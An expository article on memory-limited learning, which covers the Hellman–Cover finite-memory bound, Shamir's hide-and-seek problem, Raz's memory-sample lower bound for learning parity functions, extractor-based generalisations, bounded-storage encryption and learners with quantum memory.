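# Memory limits on learning from data that cannot be revisited

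## Learning from a stream with limited memory

Memory-limited learning is a branch of learning theory that studies how many training examples an algorithm needs if it cannot keep them. The examples arrive one at a time, and the algorithm uses each one to update what it has stored, then discards it. Some tasks require no more examples under this restriction, but researchers have proved that others require many times more, sometimes exponentially more, whatever the algorithm and however fast the computer.

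A sample is one training example, usually an input with its label. A learner's memory is the number of bits it carries from one sample to the next. A one-pass learner sees each sample once, in order. Its update rule computes a new memory state from the old state and the new sample, and its decision rule turns the last state into an answer. The theory doesn't limit the time or working space used to compute these rules, provided that only the memory state is kept when the next sample arrives. The sample complexity of a task is the number of samples a learner needs to succeed with a stated probability. A lower bound is a theorem that every algorithm of a stated kind needs at least a given amount of some resource, here samples or memory.

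### One coin

Estimating how often a coin lands heads, to within one percentage point and with 95% confidence, takes about 10,000 tosses. Recording every toss takes 10,000 bits. But the order of the tosses carries no information about how often the coin lands heads, so the learner can store just the number of tosses and the number of heads so far. Each count fits in 14 bits, and the two together give the same estimate as the full record. A memory limit of any ordinary size therefore doesn't make the estimate less accurate.

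What if even 28 bits are too many? Statisticians took up that question in the late 1960s. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, gave the learner a fixed number S of memory states, an endless supply of samples and a choice between two hypotheses about where the samples come from. Any observation has a likelihood ratio, its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Let γ be the largest such ratio divided by the smallest. If both hypotheses are equally likely at the outset, the best long-run error rate is

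1 / (γ^((S−1)/2) + 1).

Suppose the coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Then γ is 2.25, and the formula gives an error of 40% with two states, 5.5% with eight states (three bits) and 0.2% with sixteen. The obvious machine, a counter that moves up on heads and down on tails and stops at either end, does worse. With eight states it errs 16.5% of the time on this coin, by the analysis in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972). Hellman and Cover improved the counter by making its end states harder to leave. When a toss points away from an end state, the machine leaves only with a small probability, decided by a separate random draw. It therefore spends most of its time at the ends, where its guess is most likely to be right. Machines of this kind can get arbitrarily close to the error given by the formula, though in general none reaches it.

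*Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) goes through the short proof that nothing does better. If we rank the states by the ratio of how often the machine occupies them under one hypothesis to how often it does under the other, that ratio can grow by a factor of at most γ from each state to the next. Across S states it can therefore grow by a factor of at most γ^(S−1), which limits how well any assignment of guesses to states can separate the hypotheses.

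All of this concerns very small memories. A learner with B bits can store a number between 0 and 1 only to a precision of about 2^(−B). Memory therefore limits the learner only once it has enough data to estimate the number more precisely than that, which takes a number of samples exponential in B. With a few dozen bits, that is more samples than most applications can collect. According to Berg and colleagues, researchers largely abandoned the subject after some decades and have returned to it only recently.

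### One biased coordinate among many

Memory starts to matter at ordinary sizes when the learner does not know which quantity to count. Suppose each sample is a row of d signs, each +1 or −1. All but one are fair coin flips. The other, at an unknown position, is +1 with probability 1/2 + ρ, and the learner has to find it. Shamir (2013) named this the hide-and-seek problem in *Fundamental Limits of Online and Distributed Algorithms for Statistical Learning and Estimation* and used it to prove the modern theory's first results.

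A learner with room for d counters can tally every coordinate and pick the one with the highest average. After m samples, its chance of being wrong is at most 2d·exp(−mρ²/2), so the number of samples it needs grows only as log(d)/ρ². For a thousand coordinates and a bias ρ of 0.05, about 9,800 samples are enough for it to be right with 99% probability.

A thousand counters that run up to 9,800 take 14,000 bits. A learner with a tenth of that memory can track the first hundred coordinates for 9,800 samples, record the best average and its position, then clear the counters and move on to the next hundred. Each sample still contains all thousand signs, but the learner ignores nine hundred of them. Covering all ten groups of coordinates takes 98,000 samples, ten times as many as before.

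The learner can keep a little information about every coordinate, which tells it almost nothing about the one that matters, or good information about a few coordinates, which probably don't include that one. Shamir proved that no mixture of the two strategies avoids this problem. A learner that keeps b bits needs on the order of (d/b)/ρ² samples, and testing in batches achieves this up to logarithmic factors.

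The argument limits how much information the learner can gain about the biased coordinate's position. In each sample, that coordinate carries about ρ² bits of this information. A message of b bits about d coordinates carries on average at most b/d bits about any particular one, unless the learner already knows which one to favour. Standard inequalities then cap the learner's gain per sample at the smaller of these two quantities. Shamir showed that the cap is in fact their product, ρ²b/d. After m samples the learner has gained at most about mρ²b/d bits, and it cannot find the coordinate until this total is large enough.

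The theorem is about growth rates, and its constants are loose. It gives no useful bound in the example with a thousand coordinates, because it needs b to be far below d, and 1,400 bits is more than d. With a billion coordinates, the same bias and 1,000 bits of memory, it guarantees that after 220,000 samples the learner still fails at least half the time for some position of the biased coordinate, whereas a learner with all the counters is 99% sure after about 21,000. The batch method would need roughly 350 billion samples here, so the proved minimum and the known algorithm are far apart in absolute terms even where the formulas nearly match.

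The theorem also covers learners whose memory grows with each sample. Shamir let each b-bit message depend on all the earlier messages, and let the final answer depend on all of the messages. The same bound therefore applies to a learner that permanently stores b bits about each sample and can consult everything it has stored. The learner is limited by how much it extracts from each sample while the sample is available.

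Shamir's result on sparse principal component analysis does not rely on the strong assumption that memory is smaller than a single sample. Sparse principal component analysis is a standard method for finding a direction, built from few variables, along which data vary most. In its simplest form, the task is to find the one correlated pair among d variables. There are about d²/2 pairs, and tracking them all takes a counter for each. When the correlation is about 1/(d log d), a learner with all those counters needs on the order of d² samples, up to logarithmic factors, and a learner with b bits needs about d⁴/b. Online gradient methods usually keep a state about as large as the parameters they are fitting. If that state is around d bits, they need about d³ samples instead of d².

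Shamir had to design a distribution for this proof, conceded that it was "rather unnatural", and left open whether the result holds for natural distributions such as the Gaussian. In *A Unified Approach to Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Detecting Planted Structures*, Garg, Hastings and colleagues (2026) have since proved trade-offs between memory and number of samples for sparse principal component analysis on Gaussian data, and for several other problems in which a faint pattern sits in a few coordinates of otherwise random data. Their bounds are nearly tight for learners with very little memory, and also hold for learners that read the data several times.

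### Four kinds of access to data

These problems change a great deal depending on whether the learner can reread data. Lower bounds assume one of four arrangements, and a theorem that holds in one can fail in another.

The first is the one used so far, in which the learner sees fresh samples in a single pass. It can always ask for a new sample, which Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, calls "as good as the old one", but it never sees the old one again.

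A learner with several passes reads the same list of samples repeatedly, in the same order. Using the batch method, the learner with a hundred counters can test one batch per pass, so ten passes over the same 9,800 samples do what a single pass needed 98,000 samples to do. The shortage of memory now requires more reading time but no extra data. Multiple passes also make proofs harder. Lyu, Tal and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning*, point out that a learner can store something in the first pass that makes the samples of the second partly predictable, so the samples no longer behave like fresh random draws. For this reason, the lower bound on memory proved by Garg and colleagues shrinks in proportion to the number of passes.

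When the dataset is stored, the samples sit in read-only storage that does not count as memory, and the learner can look up any part of them at any time. To find the biased coordinate, it can go through the data a thousand times, one coordinate at a time, so it needs only one counter and a record of the best average so far. Known lower bounds are far weaker in this setting than for streams. In comparing the two, Raz noted that nobody had proved that an algorithm computing a function of a stored input needs even quadratic time, however small its memory, while Raz could prove that a learner with too little memory needs exponentially many samples from a stream. The difference is that a stored input does not count toward the algorithm's memory.

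In the remaining arrangement, the learner queries an oracle instead of receiving samples. It chooses a point and receives an answer about it, typically the value and slope of some function there. Its memory is the information it keeps between queries. Shamir cautioned that limits proved for oracles do not carry over directly to learners with a dataset, because a learner with the raw data can use it in ways the oracle does not allow.

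Computer scientists have also studied a "data stream" model since the 1990s, and its theorems look similar to those about learning. But they usually assume the worst possible stream, whereas a learner in the present sense gets random samples from a fixed source. A worst-case lower bound is therefore a poor guide to how much memory learning needs. Berg and colleagues show how large the difference is for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a source is. Estimating entropy to relative accuracy ε takes roughly 1/ε² bits of memory on a worst-case stream, but on the order of log(k/ε) bits on random samples from a source with k possible symbols.

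### Branching programs

Most proofs about one-pass learners describe the learner as a branching program. This is a graph with one layer for each time step and, within each layer, one vertex for each memory state the learner could be in at that time. Each vertex has one edge into the next layer for each sample that could arrive. The learner starts at the single vertex of the first layer, follows the edge that matches each sample, and gives the answer attached to the vertex where it ends up.

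For the coin, a vertex might stand for "three heads so far". In the next layer, its heads edge leads to "four heads so far" and its tails edge to "three heads so far". For the biased coordinate, each vertex has 2^d outgoing edges, one for each possible row of signs. The length of the graph is the number of samples, and its width is the largest number of vertices in a layer. For a learner with b bits of memory, the width is at most 2^b.

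A lower bound in this model covers every algorithm because the graph leaves out how the learner gets from one state to the next. Whether the learner adds one to a counter or searches through every possible answer, the graph records only an edge from the old state to the new one for that sample. A learner with unlimited computing power is still a graph of the same width, so a theorem that no graph of that width and length succeeds rules it out too. However, the existence of a small branching program for a task doesn't guarantee a practical algorithm, because there may be no known practical way to compute the program's edges.

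This also holds for randomised learners, because a learner's success rate is an average over its random choices, and some fixed set of choices does at least as well as that average. Bouland, Ding and Jain (2026) use this step in *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams* to treat every classical streaming algorithm as a deterministic graph.

The model also gives the learner a clock that doesn't count towards its memory, since each layer can have its own update rule. Hellman and Cover's machines had to use the same rule forever. If the rule may change with time, three memory states are enough to choose between two hypotheses with an error that tends to zero. Cover had earlier shown that four states are enough for a coin. The machine checks for a run of heads in one block of tosses and a run of tails in the next, using steadily longer runs, and changes its guess only when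 it sees a complete run. This removes the Hellman–Cover limit but takes a great many samples, so a lower bound for branching programs has to limit memory and samples together. The clock adds little power, because an ordinary learner facing m samples can keep its own in about log₂ m bits.

The proofs use the posterior distribution at each vertex of the graph, which is how probable each answer is given only that the learner has reached that vertex. A successful learner must end at a vertex where the posterior strongly favours the right answer. The proofs show that the learner is extremely unlikely to reach any particular vertex of this kind, then multiply by the number of vertices to bound the chance of reaching any of them. If the chance for each vertex is far enough below 2^(−b), a learner with b bits of memory has too few vertices for the total to be large. Raz used this approach to show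 that learning parity functions takes either memory quadratic in the input length or exponentially many samples, and much of the later work builds on that proof.

None of these memory bounds rests on an unproved assumption, so they were unaffected when OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. Many other hardness results had assumed this conjecture about how much time computers need to solve a basic logic problem, and they lost that support, as Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

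## Parity functions learned in one pass

A parity function outputs 1 if a hidden subset of its input bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 if it contains an even number. An n-bit string x describes the subset, with a 1 at every position that belongs to it. Each sample consists of a random n-bit string a and a label a·x, which is the function's output on a. The learner has to find x. Every x is equally likely at the start, and all the labels are correct.

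Each sample is a linear equation in the bits of x, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With n = 3, a first sample of 110 with label 1 means that x₁ + x₂ = 1. A second, 011 with label 1, means that x₂ + x₃ = 1. A third, 101 with label 0, means that x₁ + x₃ = 0, which is redundant because it is the sum of the first two equations. Two strings, 101 and 010, still fit all three samples. A fourth sample, 100 with label 1, gives x₁ = 1, so x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, and the hidden string is 101.

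The counters that found a biased coordinate don't help here, because if x contains at least two ones, each input bit on its own agrees with the label exactly half the time. A nearly correct guess at x doesn't help either, because any two different strings x give different labels on half of all inputs. A learner with 999 of 1,000 bits correct therefore predicts new labels no better than a coin toss.

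### Elimination and exhaustive search

Gaussian elimination does systematically what the example did by hand. The learner keeps every sample that is not a combination of earlier ones and solves for x when it has n of them. A random string is a combination of k stored ones with probability 2^(k−n), so redundant samples are rare until k is close to n, and the learner needs only about n + 1.6 samples on average. The drawback is that it must store all n equations. For n = 1,000, each equation takes 1,001 bits, for a total of about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes.

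Exhaustive search needs little memory. The learner stores one candidate for x, checks it against each new sample, and moves to the next candidate at the first mismatch. A wrong candidate passes each check with probability one half, so it lasts two samples on average. If the learner accepts a candidate only after it matches n + 10 labels in a row, the chance of ever accepting a wrong one is below one in a thousand. The learner stores n bits for the candidate and about log₂ n bits for the count of matches. But for n = 1,000, it needs about 2^1,000 samples on average.

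### The conjecture and the theorem

Steinhardt, Valiant and Wager conjectured in *Memory, Communication, and Statistical Queries* (2015) that every algorithm for learning parity functions on n bits needs at least n²/4 bits of memory or at least 2^(n/4) samples. Nobody had proved a comparable bound for any task. In Shamir's bounds, halving the memory doubles the number of samples, and Steinhardt and colleagues argued that purely information-theoretic proofs could not give a steeper trade-off.

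They did prove an exponential bound for a learner with a different restriction, one that permanently records at most n/4 bits about each sample and may consult all its records at the end. That bound doesn't cover a learner with ten thousand bits of memory, which can store several samples whole. They also proved their conjecture for algorithms whose memory states correspond to subspaces, meaning roughly that the memory holds only a list of equations, but they did not prove the general case.

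Raz proved in 2016 that for any constant c below 1/20 there is a positive constant α such that a one-pass learner with at most cn² bits of memory and at most 2^(αn) samples finds the hidden string x with probability at most of order 2^(−αn). The result is usually stated with c = 1/25, so that a learner with fewer than n²/25 bits needs exponentially many samples. For n = 1,000, this threshold is 40,000 bits, enough to store about forty samples, while Gaussian elimination uses a million bits.

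The limit also applies to partial answers. Raz's proof covers learners that only have to name a set of strings containing x, provided the set is defined by equations and has at most 2^(3n/5) members. For n = 1,000, a learner below the threshold therefore cannot produce even 400 independent correct equations at the end, except with tiny probability.

The constants in the original conjecture were too strong, as Raz explained in a footnote. Elimination can work without storing the full table of coefficients. After k useful samples, the learner can rearrange its equations so that x₁ appears only in the first, x₂ only in the second, and so on up to x_k. The first k columns of the table are then always the same and need no storage, which leaves about k(n−k) bits. This peaks at n²/4 when k = n/2. The learner has to discard about half its samples to keep the table in this shape, so it uses roughly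 2n of them.

A learner with 2^(n/4) samples can use even less memory. If it keeps only samples whose last n/4 positions (or very slightly fewer) are all zero, the last quarter of x drops out of the equations, leaving a problem of size 3n/4. Compact elimination solves this with (3n/4)²/4 = 9n²/64 bits, well under the conjectured n²/4. The learner can then substitute the bits it has found and solve for the rest. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore revised their conjecture in 2016 to say that a learner needs either at least (1/4 − ε)n² bits, for any ε above zero, or a number of samples exponential in n, with no exponent specified. Raz's theorem does not settle whether this holds for memories between n²/20 and n²/4 bits.

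The waiting trick works for other fractions too. With about 2^(βn) samples, for β between 0 and 1, the learner needs roughly (1−β)²n²/4 bits. For a given memory, the last steps of Raz's proof require α to stay below (5/3)(1/20 − c), less a small correction. These formulas give the following figures for n = 1,000.

| Memory in bits | Samples that the methods above need | Samples that Raz's proof shows to be too few |
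|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | about 1,002 | no bound |
| 250,000 | about 2,000 | no bound |
| 141,000 | about 2^250 | no bound |
| 40,000 | about 2^600 | 2^16 |
| 10,000 | about 2^800 | 2^66 |
| 1,010 | about 2^1,000 | 2^81 |

So at the threshold, "exponentially many" means only about 65,000 samples for a string of a thousand bits. That is far more than elimination needs but nowhere near 2^600. The guarantee grows quickly with n. At n = 10,000, the threshold is four million bits, and the proof rules out success with 2^166 samples, which is more than any learner could collect.

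### Raz's proof for learners that store equations

The proof uses branching programs and starts with learners that store only equations. The set of strings that satisfy a list of equations is called an affine subspace. After two samples in the three-bit example, the affine subspace is {101, 010}. A subspace of dimension k contains 2^k strings, and n−k independent equations define it.

In what Raz calls an affine branching program, each vertex is labeled with an affine subspace that always contains x. When a sample arrives, the learner may forget equations on its list, and it may add only equations that the list and the new sample imply. Gaussian elimination is an example.

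A memory state is informative if it holds n/5 independent equations, which is 200 when n = 1,000. Each sample adds at most one equation, so a successful learner must pass through an informative state. The next step is to find how likely the learner is to reach one particular informative state, with a specific set of 200 equations.

The input strings in those 200 equations and all their sums make up a target set of 2^200 strings. The learner's current equations generate a set in the same way. The two sets share only the zero string at the start, and the learner's set must come to contain the whole target set. Each sample can add at most one dimension to what they share, and only if its input string a is the sum of a string the learner can already generate and a string from the target set. There are at most 2^200 strings of each kind, so at most 2^400 of the 2^1,000 possible inputs are such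 sums. The chance that a given sample helps is therefore at most 2^(−600).

The learner needs 200 helpful samples. Multiplying their probabilities gives 2^(−120,000). A more careful count lowers this to about 2^(−140,000), or 2^(−0.14n²), because different pairs increasingly produce the same sum. The helpful samples may come at any points in the stream, so the probability must be multiplied by the number of ways to choose those points, which is at most m^200 for m samples. With 65,000 samples, this adds only 3,200 to the exponent.

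A learner with b bits of memory has at most 2^b such states at any one time, so if b is well below 140,000, it almost never reaches any of them. A single rare event, with a probability of around 2^(−600), could rule out only learners with up to a few hundred bits of memory, but 200 separate rare events rule out learners with tens of thousands of bits, which makes a quadratic bound possible.

### From equations to arbitrary memory

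Most learners don't store lists of equations. A learner might keep a scrambled summary of its samples, or end up in the same memory state after different samples. Suppose, in the three-bit problem, that it moves to the same state after the sample 110 with label 1 as after the sample 011 with label 1. That state implies that x₁ + x₂ = 1 or x₂ + x₃ = 1, but doesn't record which equation came from the sample. The posterior distribution is then a mixture that no single affine subspace can describe, because the strings 101 and 010 satisfy both equations and are twice as likely as 100, 011, 110 and 001, which satisfy one each.

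Raz turns any such program into an affine one by splitting its states. The simplest split, which gives each state a separate copy for every affine subspace in its mixture, produces too many copies. There are about 2^(0.16n²) subspaces with n/5 equations, and the argument above works only for programs with at most 2^(0.14n²) states in total.

So Raz groups the subspaces. If no single equation holds throughout more than a small fraction of the subspaces in a mixture (a little below 2^(−n/2)), then the mixture is almost uniform over all n-bit strings, and one copy whose label contains no equations can represent all of it. If some equation does hold throughout a larger fraction, Raz sets those subspaces apart, adds the equation to their label, and repeats the test among them. Eventually he finds a group whose combined distribution is close to uniform over the strings that satisfy the equations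 in its label. He removes that group and starts again with the remaining subspaces.

Each equation in a label can reduce the weight of the group by a factor of about 2^(n/2), later equations by somewhat less. Since the weights cannot add up to more than 1, the number of groups with up to n/5 equations is at most about 2^(0.09n²). The 1/20 in the theorem comes from 0.14 − 0.09 = 0.05. For n = 1,000, the first part of the proof could handle 140,000 bits of memory, but the conversion lowers that limit by 90,000, to 50,000. Raz describes the conversion as very wasteful. The loss comes from the proof method and is not evidence that a learner with 60,000 bits could succeed.

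Each group is only approximately uniform on its label, and the proof converts the program one layer at a time, so the errors add up over the stream. A longer stream therefore requires more groups, and more accurate ones. A learner with 40,000 bits is 10,000 bits below the limit, and each doubling of the number of samples reduces that margin by about 600 bits, of which 400 are for more accurate groups and 200 are for the extra choice of moments. After sixteen doublings the margin is nearly gone, which is why the table gives 2^16.

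The affine program follows the original one step by step, and its label contains nearly all the information the original learner has about x. The original learner could find x often only if the labels often shrank to small subspaces, which they almost never do.

### Why stored inputs give weaker bounds

According to Raz, computing some explicitly defined functions of n stored bits takes either nearly n bits of memory or time of about n·√(log n / log log n), which is barely longer than reading the input once. Progress has been slow since, and *XOR-Functions and Beyond in the Random Query Model* (Garg, Sundaresan and Velusamy, 2026) still lists as an open problem proving that memory multiplied by time must reach n^(1+ε) for some explicit function with a single output bit and some constant ε > 0.

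Parity learning is different because the data are much larger than the answer. To determine x, a learner needs about n samples of n bits each, or n² bits in total. If the input were stored where the learner could reread it, it would not count toward the learner's memory. But Raz's theorem shows that a one-pass learner needs either enough memory to hold a fixed fraction of those n² bits or exponentially many samples.

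Branching programs that can reread their input freely are also surprisingly powerful. Barrington's theorem shows that such a program needs only five memory states and polynomial length to compute any function that has a logical formula of polynomial size. Proving an exponential lower bound on the running time of even these small programs would be a major result about formulas. A one-pass learner with five memory states, by contrast, cannot learn parity functions.

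Lyu and colleagues note that a learner allowed n^(O(log n)) passes over the samples can learn parities with order n bits of memory. This takes more than polynomially many look-ups, but far fewer than exponentially many. Steinhardt and colleagues' earlier suggestion was therefore too strong. They proposed that the trade-off might survive if the samples stayed in read-only storage, so that a learner would need either order n² bits of working memory or exponentially many look-ups.

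The random query model of Garg, Sundaresan and Velusamy lies between the two cases. An unknown input of n bits stays fixed, and at each step the program receives a random position and the bit found there. If it fails to store a bit, it will see that bit again after about n more steps. For testing whether two n-bit strings are equal, they prove that memory times samples must be at least about n², up to logarithmic factors, and simple algorithms achieve this bound. Reducing memory therefore requires only proportionally more samples. In parity learning, a particular input string recurs about once in 2^n samples, so in practice the learner cannot recover what it discards.

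### Encryption against attackers with little memory

Raz's theorem also gives an encryption scheme. Alice and Bob share the secret string x. To send one bit, Alice picks a fresh random string a, which may be public, and computes b = a·x. She then adds b to her message bit, with 1 + 1 = 0 as before. Bob knows x and a, so he computes the same b and adds it again to recover the message. With x = 101 and a = 110, b is 1, and Alice sends a message bit of 1 as 0.

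An eavesdropper who already knows some of the messages can work out b for each of them, and every pair (a, b) is a parity sample. Raz assumes the worst case, in which the eavesdropper sees all the earlier pairs. For n = 1,000, an attacker with 125 kilobytes of memory would have the key after about 1,002 pairs. Until the number of uses is exponential in n, an attacker with less than 5 kilobytes cannot find the key or predict the next b noticeably better than by guessing. This holds regardless of the attacker's computing power, and adding memory later does not recover samples that were not stored.

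Cryptographers have studied security against attackers with limited memory since Ueli Maurer proposed the idea in 1992. Earlier schemes relied on a public source that sends out more random bits than the attacker can store, so the number of steps needed to encrypt grew at least in proportion to the attacker's memory. Raz's scheme takes n steps to encrypt a bit, and an attacker needs n²/25 bits of memory to break it. The advantage is limited to short messages, because encrypting n bits takes about n² steps, which is no better than the earlier schemes.

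The scheme is hardly practical against a modern attacker. To be safe from someone with one terabyte of storage, Alice and Bob would need n to be about 14 million, which means a key of nearly two megabytes and 14 million random bits for every bit they send.

### Learners with some quantum memory

Simulating a quantum memory of k qubits can require on the order of 2^k classical bits, so Raz's theorem restricts a learner with a few dozen qubits very little. For n = 1,000, it cannot rule out learners with more than about 20 qubits, since 2^20 bits is already more than elimination needs. It was not known whether a small quantum memory could make parity learning easy.

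Liu, Raz and Zhan (2023), in *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning with Classical-Quantum Hybrid Memory*, showed that a learner with both kinds of memory needs order n² classical bits, order n qubits, or exponentially many samples. For example, n²/1,000 bits together with n/1,000 qubits are not enough without exponentially many samples. For a hidden string x of a million bits, that is a billion bits and a thousand qubits. The linear bound on qubits is nontrivial because the learner has ample classical memory to write down the n bits of x, so the bound applies to qubits used as a working aid.

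Their proof builds on a later version of the classical argument that doesn't use subspaces. That version fixes a target posterior concentrated enough to be useful, and tracks how much the learner's current posterior overlaps with it. Most samples cut both the current posterior and this overlap almost in half, so the overlap stays about the same after rescaling. A sample that cuts them unevenly can double the overlap, but the probability of such a sample is exponentially small in n. The learner needs a number of doublings proportional to n, which again makes the total probability exponentially small in n². Liu and colleagues count the doublings and extend this count to quantum states.

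One step of the classical proof is particularly hard to extend to quantum memory. For each x, the proof discards the rare memory states that already point strongly to that x. This affects nothing else in the classical case because the states are distinct. Quantum states can overlap, so discarding one for a single x can badly distort what the others reveal.

The theorem implies that encryption schemes like Raz's, and several later protocols built on parity learning, are secure against attackers with a modest quantum memory. Liu and colleagues mention other protocols that are secure against attackers with limited classical memory but can be broken with an exponentially smaller quantum memory.

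Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, proved that a quantum computer whose size grows only as a power of log D can solve certain classification problems with D features from a stream of random samples, and that no classical machine of size D^0.99 can solve them with the same number of samples. Bouland and colleagues proved an exponential advantage in memory for a search problem whose data arrive in uniformly random order. They could not directly use Raz's method to prove the limit on classical memory, because it works for problems with one hidden solution and theirs has exponentially many.

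Quantum devices can also take advantage of the fact that parity learning is hard for classical machines, without solving the problem themselves. In *How to Verify that a Small Device is Quantum, Unconditionally*, Malavolta and Mour (2025) designed a test in which a verifier sends a device parity samples one at a time. An honest device with n + 2 qubits starts in a superposition of all possible strings and reports one measured bit per sample. It finishes in a superposition of two strings, whose difference reveals x. The device cannot read out both strings, but it can use the superposition to pass a final check more often than any classical machine with less than n²/20 bits of memory. To match its success rate, a classical machine would have to hold enough information about both strings to find x, which Raz's theorem rules out with so little memory.

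It is an open question whether a quantum learner could find x with on the order of n qubits. The bound of Liu and colleagues does not rule it out, but they knew of no algorithm that does it, and neither did Malavolta and Mour two years later.

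## The condition that makes other classes of functions hard

Raz's proof for parity functions relied on every sample being a linear equation, so it did not apply to other tasks. A year later, *A Time-Space Lower Bound for a Large Class of Learning Problems* (Raz, 2017) gave a more general method. The method requires only a table of labels, with a row for each possible input and a column for each candidate function. Each entry is the label, +1 or −1, that the column's function gives to the row's input. For parity functions on two bits, with +1 standing for an even number of ones, the table looks like this.

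| Input | x = 00 | x = 01 | x = 10 | x = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 01 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 10 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 11 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

One column is the hidden function. A sample consists of a random row and that row's entry in the hidden column. If the row is 01 and the entry is −1, only columns 01 and 11 remain possible.

### The extractor condition

A block consists of the entries where any set of rows meets any set of columns, not necessarily adjacent. The bias of a block is the absolute value of its average entry. It is 0 if +1 and −1 are equally common and 1 if all the entries are the same. A table meets the extractor condition with parameters k, ℓ and r if every block with at least a fraction 2^(−k) of the rows and 2^(−ℓ) of the columns has a bias of at most 2^(−r). The name comes from randomness extractors, which combine two weakly random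 sources into a nearly fair coin toss.

Garg, Raz and Tal proved in *Extractor-Based Time-Space Lower Bounds for Learning* (2017) that a one-pass learner for such a table needs either memory of order k·ℓ or at least 2^(order r) samples. A learner with less memory and fewer samples finds the hidden function with probability at most 2^(−order r). Its probability of producing a rule that predicts new labels noticeably better than guessing is similarly small.

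Parity functions meet the condition because any two different columns of their table agree on exactly half the rows. As vectors with 2^n entries, the columns are therefore perpendicular, and each has squared length 2^n. The sum of any q columns then has squared length q·2^n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the entries of this sum in any p rows add up to at most √(p·q·2^n), so a block of p rows and q columns has a bias of at most √(2^n/(p·q)). With p and q both equal to 2^(3n/4), the bias is at most 2^(−n/4). So k, ℓ and r can all be n/4, and the theorem again gives a quadratic bound on memory and an exponential bound on samples. For large n, it also raises the memory threshold for parities from the first proof's n²/20 to just below n²/12.

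No table can have a threshold much above the logarithm of the number of rows times the logarithm of the number of columns, because a learner with that much memory can store enough samples to single out one column, then search for it. Raz's 2017 method described the table by one number, its largest singular value, and could not prove a threshold above the square of the smaller logarithm. Using separate parameters for rows and columns gives the full product, which is much larger when a task has many more functions than inputs, or the reverse.

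A table whose entries are independent coin flips meets the condition with very high probability, with k and ℓ each equal to half the corresponding logarithm, unless one side is exponentially longer than the other. So a class of functions chosen at random is almost always hard to learn with little memory. Classes that are easy to learn have some structure that a small record can capture.

### The proof for general tables

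The proof follows the posterior distribution, which starts uniform over the columns. A memory state is informative if its posterior is at least as concentrated as one spread evenly over a fraction 2^(−2ℓ) of the columns. A learner that often succeeds must often reach an informative state. The values of k and ℓ here are somewhat smaller than in the condition, which affects only the constants.

Garg, Raz and Tal measure the learner's progress towards a given informative state by comparing the learner's current posterior with the posterior at that state. They multiply the probabilities that the two posteriors assign to each column, add up the products, and scale the sum so that it starts at 1. This overlap is more than 2^(2ℓ) at the informative state.

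In the version of this argument that Liu and colleagues extended to quantum memory, a sample that splits the posterior and the overlap evenly leaves the rescaled overlap unchanged, and an uneven split can roughly double it. The extractor condition guarantees a nearly even split for all but a fraction 2^(−k) of the rows. To raise the rescaled overlap from 1 to 2^(2ℓ), the learner therefore needs about 2ℓ samples from these exceptional rows, and the probability of getting them all is around 2^(−2kℓ).

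Counting these doublings directly would be difficult because one memory state can stand for many histories with different numbers of them. The proof instead tracks the kth power of the overlap, averaged over everything that could happen to the learner. An exceptional sample multiplies this power by at most about 2^k and has a probability of at most 2^(−k). With a power slightly below k, exceptional samples therefore add almost nothing to the average. Merging histories cannot raise the average either, because the posterior of a merged state is a weighted average of the posteriors that lead into it, and the kth power of an average is never more than the average of the kth powers. This short step replaces a wasteful one in Raz's first proof, which converted memory states into lists of equations.

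The average therefore stays far below 2^(2kℓ) for the whole stream. If the learner reached the informative state with probability p, that state alone would contribute p·2^(2kℓ) to the average, so p can be at most about 2^(−2kℓ). Multiplying this bound by the number of memory states, as in the parity proof, shows that a learner whose memory is a small enough fraction of kℓ bits almost never reaches any informative state. The proof uses the limit on memory only in this step.

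The splits are even only while the posterior is spread out, so the proof stops following the learner in three cases. It stops if the learner reaches an informative state (the case just described), if the posterior gives the true function more than 2^(2ℓ+2r) times its original probability, or if the learner could already predict the next label noticeably better than by guessing. Each of the last two events has probability at most 2^(−2r) per sample, and therefore at most 2^(−r) over 2^r samples. If none of the three happens, the learner's final guess is right with probability at most 2^(−r). The proof covers only about 2^r samples because these exceptions could become likely over a much longer stream.

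### Sparse parities, decision trees and polynomials

Kol, Raz and Tal (2016), in *Time-Space Hardness of Learning Sparse Parities*, had already extended the original parity proof to hidden strings with few ones. The extractor condition also implies their results, as well as new results for polynomials. The table lists the main thresholds without constant factors. A learner with less memory than the amount in the third column needs at least the number of samples in the fourth.

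| Class | Definition | Memory | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse parities | Parity of exactly s of the n input bits, with s up to n/2 | n·s | 2^(order s) |
| Sparser parities | The same, with s up to n^0.9 | n·s^0.99 | s^(order s) |
| Small juntas | Functions that depend on at most log₂ n of the n input bits | n·(log n)^0.99 | n^(order log log n) |
| Small decision trees | Charts that check one input bit at a time and have at most n end points | n·(log n)^0.99 | n^(order log log n) |
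| Small DNF formulas | An "or" of at most n clauses, each an "and" of input bits or their opposites | n·(log n)^0.99 | n^(order log log n) |
| Low-degree polynomials | Sums, with 1 + 1 = 0, of products of at most d out of v input bits, with N possible products | N·v/d | 2^(order v/d) |

The results for juntas, trees and formulas all come from sparse parities. A parity of log₂ n bits is a junta. A decision tree with n leaves can compute it by checking those bits in turn, and a DNF formula can list the combinations with an odd number of ones. So a learner that can learn every function in one of these classes can also learn these parities. An approximately correct rule is enough. Different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so only one is close to the learner's rule, and a learner with unlimited computing power can find it.

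The thresholds for these three classes are only slightly above the length of one sample. With n = 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 parities of ten bits, and 90 samples are almost always enough to identify the correct one. A learner could therefore solve the problem by storing those samples, which take 90,000 bits, and searching for the parity that fits them. The lower bound is of order 10,000 bits, with an unspecified constant.

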